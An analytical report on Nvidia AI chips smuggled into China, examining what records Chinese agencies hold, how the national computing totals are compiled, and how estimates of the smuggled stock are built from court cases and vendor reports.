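In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 into the mainland, and small quantities had crossed through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Regulators had told companies in the summer that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there. But Hong Kong has too few data centers for so many chips and may not have enough electricity, according to Now Finance.

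The chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the smuggled chips in China at the end of 2025, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing could add that computing power by approving imports of the chips, at something like $27,000 each, but it hasn't done so. This weakens the case that Beijing tolerates smuggling because it will take whatever computing power it can get.

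Price could explain why Beijing would refuse legal chip imports but tolerate smuggled ones, though no official is known to have said so. A company that can buy H200s at list price has little use for Huawei's chips, but one that must pay five times the factory price for a B300 server will probably do so only for work that Chinese chips do badly. Smuggling would then resemble trade under a very high tariff, giving China some of the best chips without losing Huawei many customers. A simpler explanation is that officials can stop a shipment addressed to Tencent but not one with a false label.

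### Three conditions of knowledge

"Beijing knows about the chips" could mean several things, and the absence of a published count is compatible with any of these conditions:

- **Not knowing.** The owner knows what it has, but no official does.
- **Knowing without a written record.** Officials have learned about the chips, perhaps in a meeting with the owner, but have put nothing on file.
- **Recording without disclosure.** An agency has the information on file and keeps it from outsiders, possibly including other Chinese agencies.

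What Beijing knows, and whether it has records, would matter a lot if China ever had to declare its chips. If the government doesn't know about the smuggled chips, it would have to search for them. If officials know but wrote nothing down, it would have to find those officials and hope they remember. If an agency has files, someone would have to order the agency to open them.

| Episode | Condition it supports | Why |
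|---|---|---|
| H20 notices and RTX Pro 6000D order, 2025 | Knowing without a written record, weakly | The CAC knew some of the likely buyers, which it could have learned in conversation |
| Port inspections, autumn 2025 | Recording without disclosure for declared chips, not knowing for disguised ones | Officers went back to old declarations, but strict checks make sense only if they distrusted the paperwork |
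| Ban on Nvidia chips in ByteDance's new data centers, November 2025 | Knowing, with or without a record | Regulators need to see what ByteDance installs |
| H200 halt, January 2026 | Knowing without a written record, weakly | Officials gave instructions in meetings and left their formal status unclear |
| H200 approvals, from July 2026 | Recording without disclosure | Companies had to justify their purchases and get the NDRC's approval |
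| Request for RTX PRO 5500 purchase plans, September 2026 | Recording without disclosure | Companies reported to the ministry, and the public heard of it through a leak |
| H200s arriving by indirect routes, November 2026 | Not knowing, or knowing without a written record | Reuters's sources knew of the shipments but gave no number |

The best evidence of record-keeping concerns chips that Washington allows. An NDRC file on Tencent's 10,000 H200s would not help investigators find a B300 in Guizhou. Of these episodes, only the port inspections clearly involved smuggled chips, and there customs was interested in records it suspected were false. A false declaration still gives investigators an importer and a date, but they can't get a chip count from it without finding the goods.

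At the January meetings, officials seem to have avoided putting the ban in writing, perhaps so that they could reverse it quietly or deny it to Washington. But officials who avoid written orders may still take careful notes on what companies tell them.

### Buyers the regulators didn't summon

The companies in these reports are mostly very large. The CAC can call ByteDance and Alibaba to a meeting, but it would struggle to do the same with every trading company that has bought a few servers, and it may not know their names. Dealers in Shenzhen were still selling advanced Nvidia chips openly in November 2026, a year after the port inspections began.

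A single smuggling case can involve more than enough chips to break the training limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, with illegally selling servers to Chinese customers in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers. At eight chips each, those servers hold 1,040 chips.

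Prices also suggest that the inspections did little to stop smuggled chips at first. In April 2026, about six months after the inspections began, a B300 server still cost less than twice its factory price, and tax and the middlemen's usual margins would account for some of the markup. Prices rose steeply between April and September. If customs had closed the route in October 2025, that rise should have come sooner.

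Defenders of the view that Beijing knows could reply that big companies end up using many of the small companies' chips. A regulator with power over the internet company that uses the Guizhou startup's servers could demand a list of everything the company rents, and so learn about those servers without having heard of the startup. It seems Beijing could find out this way, but there are no reports that regulators have asked for such lists. The ban on ByteDance, as reported, applied to chips that ByteDance itself deployed. If the ban didn't cover rented chips, it gave the company a reason to rent.

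Small purchases sometimes become public, too. A university's procurement result dated October 21, 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Officials had discussed exemptions for universities in January, so the purchase may have been authorized. Either way, the university evidently didn't mind disclosing it, and officials could have used the notice to start counting the university's H200s.

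Beijing therefore seems to know a lot about the legal purchases of a few very large buyers. Smaller buyers matter more to the question of smuggled chips, and the evidence that Beijing could find out what they have bought is much stronger than the evidence that it has done so.

### Whether tight legal imports help the smugglers

Refusing legal imports probably sends some buyers to smugglers. AsiaOne reports that Chinese buyers turned to intermediaries and indirect routes because authorized supply was tight, and that this pushed up unofficial prices. The university paid about $38,000 more per card than the $27,000 that Chinese companies expected to pay for bulk orders. With a gap that large, somebody will try to smuggle cards in from Hong Kong. If 1% of the chips stored there were smuggled across the border, that would be 6,000 chips, slightly more than the Guizhou data center holds.

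Beijing's own restrictions can cause chips to go uncounted, including some that would not be smuggled in the American sense. If Washington licenses an H200 for a Chinese customer and the customer's agent sneaks it past mainland customs, the agent breaks a Chinese order and perhaps no American rule. The chip would still be missing from the customs records.

Beijing's restrictions didn't create the smuggling trade. Most of the $1 billion wave of smuggling in 2025 came before Beijing had told anyone to avoid the H20. Beijing also can't do much to reduce demand for smuggled B300s by approving more imports, because Washington doesn't allow B300s to be sold to China. More H200s would satisfy some of the buyers who now want B300s, but far from all of them.

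The American rule of November 2026 on renting computing power abroad may well matter more. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story of December 2, reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget. Its president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Beijing has wanted this shift since 2025, but the companies are reacting to Washington's rule, so the shift is poor evidence of Beijing's control.

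Chinese chipmakers can't fill all the new orders. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has had trouble expanding, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Large companies would find the gray market a poor substitute. Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 4,000 B300 servers at the factory price, but only about 750 at the $3 million that sellers were asking in early December, if that many were available. A smaller AI company that needs a few dozen servers might pay that price. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, has warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

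Rationing also gives Beijing better records of the chips it lets in but worse records of the rest. A company that applies to the NDRC leaves a file with its name and its reasons for wanting the chips. If the NDRC turns it down and it goes to a middleman in Shenzhen instead, the chips may enter China declared as something else, under another company's name.

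## The view that records exist but no one has combined them

A third explanation for the missing count is that the Chinese state already holds much of the information, but it is scattered across customs and tax offices, city governments, universities and the military. On this view, nobody had to decide against a count. Combining the records would be a substantial task, and it may not be anyone's responsibility.

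### Why the records stay apart

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China decided on big energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was split among ministries and provinces. Many of these had equal rank and couldn't give each other orders, so they had to bargain unless someone senior stepped in. Political scientists call this fragmented authoritarianism. Customs and the industry ministry are in that position today, so neither can order the other to hand over its files. But power is more centralized under Xi Jinping than it was in the 1980s, so the theory is weaker for anything the top leaders care about.

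Jeremy Wallace, another political scientist, argues in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) that China's leaders long ran the country by a few numbers, above all economic growth, and paid much less attention to what those numbers left out, such as pollution, debt and corruption. Local officials also had reason to falsify the numbers. In an earlier paper, Wallace compared the growth that provinces reported with the growth of their electricity use, which fewer people watch. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed.

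Computing power has become one of the numbers that officials watch. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued with other agencies in 2023, set targets for each year to 2025. The plan aimed for more than 300 exaflops by then, 35% of it for AI. (One exaflops is 10^18 operations a second.)

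Local governments compete to build computing capacity. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has 125 exaflops and aims to become the "world compute valley," according to 廉 (2026). It spends 128 million yuan a year to support the industry and has set up a 3-billion-yuan technology fund. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, a lesser-known city on the Yangtze, subsidizes both computing and the electricity for it, and that its 2-billion-yuan fund has already paid out more than half its money.

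Some of this building has outpaced demand. A November 2025 report by CAICT, MIIT's think tank, found that use varies widely among AI computing centers and said that those built by local governments and state investors in particular need to become more useful. Under a 2024 central plan for data centers, a city whose existing centers have filled less than half their racks should generally not plan new large ones. A mayor who wants another data center therefore has a reason to report that the existing racks are full. The plan makes four central agencies responsible for applying this limit, "according to their respective duties."

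A mayor in that position benefits from including smuggled chips in the city's total, but not from recording how they arrived. From Wallace's argument, we would expect roughly this pattern, with many figures for exaflops and few for where the chips came from. China's surveys only partly fit this prediction.

### What data centers have to report

MIIT keeps a national register of data centers. Operators must enter every center with more than 100 standard racks, according to *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice from Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会). A standard rack represents 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. Ignoring cooling, an operator could run about 25 of these servers, or 200 chips, without registering. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster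 of more than 16 chips.

In spring 2025, MIIT, the NDRC and the National Data Administration ordered a nationwide survey of computing centers, including those still under construction or only planned. Shanghai's notice on the survey, dated April 17, required companies to report, among other things, the number of chips and the share of them made in China. Companies had until April 22 to send in two stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

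This counts against the idea that Beijing deliberately avoids recording foreign chips, since a government determined not to know about them would hardly have included the question. If a center reports 1,000 chips and a Chinese share of 40%, officials can work out that it has 600 foreign ones. Some of those could be H20s that Nvidia sold legally, so the answer doesn't reveal smuggling, but a compute cap would apply to legal and smuggled chips alike. Officials were worried about leaks, and the commission forbade anyone to disclose or sell the survey data, but it still collected the data.

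The survey probably missed a lot. Shanghai addressed its notice to telecom operators, computing infrastructure companies and cloud companies, but not to universities or the military. The commission threatened to hold people accountable for bad data, but the notice contains nothing about site inspections. A company with smuggled chips also has reason to overstate its share of Chinese chips, both to hide the smuggled ones and because Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips.

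Xiamen, a port city in the southeast, has designed a much more detailed system. Under its November 2025 reporting template, data centers on the city's platform are to submit the brand, model and speed of every AI card, along with IDs for the card and its server. They are also to report each customer's daily use, split into fields named "domestic" and "nvidia." City officials could then learn from the data centers which companies rent Nvidia chips, without asking the companies. The template has no field for how a card entered China. Its sample entries are made up, so it is evidence of what Xiamen planned to collect, not of what records the city has.

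Other systems overlap with these. Energy inspectors in Shanghai list computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). The city's data bureau has a separate platform, and in its 2026 call for partners it invites computing suppliers to join and report the type and scale of their resources. MIIT is also setting up a network of national, regional and industry nodes that will give computing resources unique ID codes. The same supplier could appear in all of these systems, measured in different ways, while a small university lab could be missing from all of them.

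MIIT is trying to fix this. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces and at major companies by the end of the year, according to a state television report. The report mentions neither chip models nor where chips were made. An April 2026 draft technical standard from a trade association in Guangxi lists poor data exchange among the problems that monitoring platforms should solve, and names a single national account of computing power as a goal. The draft carries little weight, and the English title on its cover, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications," has nothing to do with computing. But its drafters evidently didn't think the single account already existed.

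Agencies may also have a legal reason to keep their records apart. China's Statistics Law lets officials use survey answers that identify a respondent only for statistics, as the National Data Administration notes in its survey rules of January 2025. If the computing surveys fall under that law, which isn't clear, MIIT couldn't just pass a company's answers to customs investigators.

### 1,882 exaflops

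China does publish a national total. Zhang Yunming, an MIIT vice minister, announced on April 21, 2026 that the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An MIIT briefing reprinted in GMTEight's *In the first quarter, China's digital industry revenue reached 9.5 trillion yuan* (2026) adds that the figure measures speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In the *People's Daily*, 刘 (2026), *一季度数字产业收入增长12.9%*, reported the total without that detail.

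None of these accounts breaks the total down by chip model, maker or country of origin, or explains how MIIT compiled it. The briefing also reports 14.45 million standard racks in use. The register uses the same unit, so the total probably draws on the register. If so, it would miss many small sites. Officials used to rely more on estimates. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from the think tank CAICT, estimated general-purpose computing power from servers alone, leaving out PCs and phones.

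An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, so 1,882 exaflops equals about 1.9 million H100s. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100s, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT. Epoch AI's central estimates for the same date imply about 2 million H100-equivalents with the smuggled chips and 1.3 million without them. The official figure is almost exactly halfway between the two, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it includes smuggled chips.

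Older totals are even harder to use. A 2025 column on the news site 环球网 put AI computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. An MIIT vice minister quoted in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) put it at 788 exaflops six months later. China surely didn't install nearly 700 exaflops of chips in half a year. The lower figure may be for 32-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do much more slowly.

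Local figures have the same problem. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports that the rich coastal province had 284 data centers and 65.5 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Hohhot's total, 96% of which is for AI, is nearly twice that. The gap could be real, since Hohhot is a national data center hub, but adding or comparing such figures is unreliable without knowing that both places measured the same thing.

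A breakdown by maker is possible. IDC, an American market research firm, estimated that Nvidia had 34% of Chinese accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026. MIIT has far more power to demand answers than IDC, and it may already have a better breakdown that it doesn't publish, especially after the 2025 survey.

### Public documents that name banned chips

Chinese institutions sometimes publish the names of chips they aren't supposed to be able to buy. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The documents describe projects and equipment deals built around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 and worth more than 23 billion yuan (US$3.4 billion; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). The buyers include local government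 ventures, universities and regional computing centers.

That sum covers plans and signed contracts as well as completed installations, and includes buildings and power systems, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. Some of the centers are already running. One site in Gansu province was expecting thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived. Reuters also couldn't establish how the chips that did arrive had reached their users.

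In an earlier investigation, from July 2025, Bloomberg found from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Bloomberg didn't show that the companies had obtained the chips, but local officials had approved projects whose paperwork specified hardware that Washington had banned.

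The C4ADS study is much smaller but covers actual purchases. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips came bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so 56 is a minimum. A purchase record also doesn't prove that anyone has installed the chip. Separately, C4ADS used trade data to find 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They averaged about $270,000, roughly the price of one H100 server.

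A public record can also be nearly useless for counting chips. In June 2026 the national supercomputing center in Jinan, which has been under US sanctions since 2021, announced that it had bought RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktops for 148,500 yuan ($22,000). Both are Nvidia products, but the announcement lists the brand as Yixin, the seller's own, and the quantity as "one batch," according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). Neither product matters much to a compute cap. But an official who searched the procurement site for "Nvidia" would miss this purchase, and one who found it still couldn't tell how many cards the center had bought.

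This looks like offices following their own rules. A local planning office needs to know what a project will contain, and a university has to publish the results of its tenders. Neither is responsible for protecting chip smugglers from American investigators. If Beijing had a firm policy of hiding the chips, it would presumably have stopped such notices once they had exposed military buyers. But officials who simply didn't care about American law would also have let the notices continue.

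### Servers from Malaysia

Customs may have the most valuable records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its April 2026 report drew its evidence of diversion mainly from indictments and journalism, so the trade data provide an independent check.

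China recorded more than six times as much of this trade as Malaysia did. China's figure would probably be the smaller one if its customs had been avoiding a record or importers had been hiding the servers from customs. A smuggler has good reason to conceal a Chinese destination when a server leaves Malaysia, because American investigators look for it. Once the server reaches China, declaring it honestly is the easiest way to get it through customs. Importers seem to have declared at least these servers accurately, and customs should have a declaration for each entry.

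Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Countries usually attribute imports to the place where the goods were made and exports to the last known destination. If a Malaysian-made server goes to China through Hong Kong, Chinese customs may record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn began mass production there in 2023, and Supermicro had begun shipping from new capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month by the end of 2024, according to TrendForce (2025).

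The totals also don't show which chips were imported, because a trade category for servers can include both AI machines and ordinary ones. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 12,800 eight-chip H100 servers at 2025 prices, or far more servers without accelerators. A customs officer could learn more from the individual declarations, but only if importers had stated the model truthfully. The B300s that dealers say now enter in disguise would be recorded in another category, if at all.

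### How well divided authority explains the gap

Chinese agencies can work together when someone orders them to. Three of them ran the 2025 survey, and customs coordinated its port checks that autumn with the internet regulator. The survey answers are now more than a year and a half old. If the agencies have added them up, Beijing has at least a rough count of foreign chips in commercial data centers. Divided authority would then explain why the count is poor, but not why Beijing hasn't published it.

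The theory also does little to explain why Beijing tolerates the trade. Indifference to American law and the wish for better chips explain that more convincingly, and both are compatible with scattered records. But divided authority explains the records alone better than the other two explanations do, because it fits the overlapping registers, the incompatible totals and the public notices, and doesn't depend on a secret order that nobody has found.

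The best test would be to compare a data center's survey answers with the machines in the building. If chips known to be smuggled appeared in the answers, the central government would have more information than it admits. If they were missing, investigators could ask whether the company had lied, the city had changed the figures, or the form did not cover that kind of chip. No outsider has published such a comparison.

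The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Checked" means public evidence bears directly on the prediction, though that evidence is usually incomplete.

| Subject | Explanation | Prediction | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Deliberate non-recording | Central surveys avoid questions that would reveal foreign chips | Checked: wrong for the 2025 survey |
| Records | Beijing knows and restricts | A central agency knows who holds which Nvidia chips | Partly checked: true of some approved purchases, unknown for smuggled chips |
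| Records | Divided authority | Several offices hold partial records that don't match | Checked: right |
| Enforcement | Deliberate non-recording | Officials avoid inspections that would create records | Checked: wrong for the port checks since autumn 2025 |
| Enforcement | Beijing knows and restricts | Checks tighten and loosen by chip model, on central orders | Checked: right for ports and the largest companies |
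| Enforcement | Divided authority | Strictness varies by agency and place | Partly checked: strict ports coexist with open sales in Shenzhen, but there is no comparison of provinces |
| Reaction to exposure | Deliberate non-recording | Offices stop recording chip models once reporters find them | Partly checked: a university still published a model in October 2026, but internal files are secret |
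| Reaction to exposure | Beijing knows and restricts | Beijing punishes buyers who defied its orders and leaves the others alone | Not checked |
| Reaction to exposure | Divided authority | Agencies refer questions elsewhere, and other offices carry on publishing | Partly checked: the foreign ministry referred reporters elsewhere, and public notices continued |

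## How many chips are missing from any national count

The only public estimates that bear on China's uncounted chips come from outsiders, and they cover how many chips smugglers brought in. The most detailed is Epoch AI's central figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. This isn't quite the same as the number of uncounted chips, because Chinese records include some smuggled chips and omit some legal ones. On fairly ordinary assumptions, about 400,000 H100-equivalents are missing from any national count, but the number could be close to zero or more than a million.

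### Starting from the missing chips

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at each of those points. The two estimates should roughly agree if both are sound.

The first estimate starts with twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and newspaper investigations. They range from a student with six A100s to the Supermicro scheme, with about 80,000 chips. Together they involve some 157,000 chips, with the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that computing power.

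Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It also subtracts about a fifth to allow for mistakes in the reporting.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or reporters have found. Epoch AI estimates this rate at about 25%, partly because authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The result is a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

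The table shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. The middle column divides the full 300,000 by that rate. The right-hand column starts from about 153,000, the number left if both big cases fall in the middle of their ranges and a fifth of the total is wrong.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total with no discounts (H100-equivalents) | Total after discounts (H100-equivalents) |
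|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,200,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 500,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws random values for every uncertain input, but the right-hand column is close to the simulation's range. Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10–80% in its text and 10–60% in a footnote. This discrepancy changes only the low end of the estimate, by about 65,000 H100-equivalents in the right-hand column, while lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds more than 900,000.

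The assumed detection rate matters most, and tax evasion is weak evidence for it. At 25%, three chips went unnoticed for every one on the list. Two schemes make up nearly all of the list, so the unnoticed chips would have to come from several more schemes of that size or from a great many small ones. Big schemes are presumably easier to spot, which suggests that fewer of them remain hidden. But American officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so other large cases may be under investigation now.

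### Starting from the sellers

The second estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Most of the evidence comes from news reports. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips. From this evidence, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

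A rough estimate for 2024 multiplies the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor, to get 118,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that middlemen handle 82% of the trade, and some buyers arrange their own imports. Including those imports raises the total to about 144,000. A few very large sellers can push it well above that. Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20.

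Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weak point is the estimate of sales per vendor, whose high value is 59 times the low one. Double counting is another risk because many middlemen can handle one sale. If three vendors each tell a reporter about the same server, it could be counted as three sales.

### Combining the two

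Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because the indictments contain specific quantities. This produces the median of 660,000 and the 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, or 58,000 eight-chip servers.

The combined median is higher than one might expect from 530,000 and 700,000. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging the draws lets those values raise the median.

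Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which is reasonable only if their errors tend to be independent. If they always erred in the same direction, the low end would be between 180,000 and 230,000 and the high end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The true range is probably somewhat wider than the published one, because both estimates depend heavily on what journalists found, and five of the twelve diversion cases, all small, are also evidence for the resale estimate.

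### The Supermicro servers

The three defendants in the $2.5 billion case are Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, its former Taiwan sales manager, Steven Chang, and a contractor, Willy Sun. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, but according to Epoch AI, the indictment states outright only that $510 million worth did, in April and May of 2025. If no others did, the case would account for about 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 141,000, assuming the same mix of chips.

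Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is strong evidence that servers went to China, but it doesn't establish how many. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, so a public test of the $2.5 billion figure is still months away (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

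Prosecutors also allege that the group set up dummy servers to fool auditors and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to the dummies. If that is true, even an auditor who visits a warehouse and checks every serial number can record servers as present when they are already in China.

### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

The Megaspeed figure is much less certain. It is the gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, since most seem to be from the fast Blackwell generation.

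*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes later Bloomberg reporting that describes a 50,000-chip gap differently. According to that reporting, the count Nvidia gave US officials of its hardware partners' sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 chips too low. Undercounting sales is a different problem from empty racks, and it isn't clear whether the two gaps concern the same chips.

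Bloomberg also found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025, Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips they held.

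On November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) jointly confirmed a criminal investigation that grew out of an inquiry Commerce opened in 2024. A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other entities on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). A significant risk is a much lower standard than proof. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore had already questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, but that it is still investigating the company.

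On December 8, prosecutors unsealed the first known charges, an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Nobody has proved the allegation in court, but it makes it more likely that at least some of the missing chips went to China.

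In the simplified calculation above, with a 25% detection rate, the total is about 434,000 H100-equivalents if no Megaspeed chips reached China and 790,000 if all 50,000 did. Better evidence may eventually come from a "comprehensive census" of Megaspeed's processors, which the company has hired an American law firm to lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). If the firm published serial numbers and locations for every processor Megaspeed imported, and outsiders could check them, the middle estimate of 610,000 should fall by nearly 30%.

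### Why the other estimates add little

Two other groups have published estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure.

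| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The three medians are within a factor of about 1.5 of each other, and each group's range covers the others' medians. But this agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates share data and methods. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure but counts each chip as a full H100. CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s, so ChinaTalk's total is perhaps 37,000 too high. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to the CNAS one. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales per vendor from CNAS, and it thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells,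 all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The estimates also shift with the same news. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures is better evidence of large-scale smuggling because it doesn't depend on vendor counts or prosecutors, though it can't establish the total.

A different check starts from how much computing China uses. In the demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents of installed chips. Assuming that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, he divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. Zakaria's supply-side total was also about 2.8 million, including roughly a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

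The match is sensitive to the assumed utilization. At 24% instead of 20%, the demand-side total would fall by about 450,000, as much as ChinaTalk's estimate of the entire smuggled stock. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle at night or between training runs. Only about 271,000 H100-equivalents would be running on average, and dividing that by 20% gives less than 1.4 million.

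### What is known about 2026

All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025. IDC attributed 34% of Chinese accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 to Nvidia, but that figure combines smuggled and legal chips.

Still, legal supply was very thin in those months because Beijing was holding back both the H200 and Nvidia's weaker models. Smugglers probably supplied a good part of the 34%, unless distributors were still selling old stock or IDC counted many less powerful workstation cards. A share of shipments is also a poor measure of computing power if a B300 and a workstation card each count as one unit.

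New court cases add fairly few chips. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of servers to China, Constantin reports. That sum would buy about 4,400 chips at the B300 server's factory price, or 9,600 at the H100 server's. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold some 7,300 chips at eight each. With the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case, the three cases total at most about 18,000 chips, compared with the 157,000 on Epoch AI's list.

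Even if some of these shipments took place before 2026, they don't necessarily raise the estimate for 2025. They add to the known cases, but they also mean that investigators have found a larger share of the smuggling. Because the estimate is the known number divided by the detection rate, it could stay the same when both rise.

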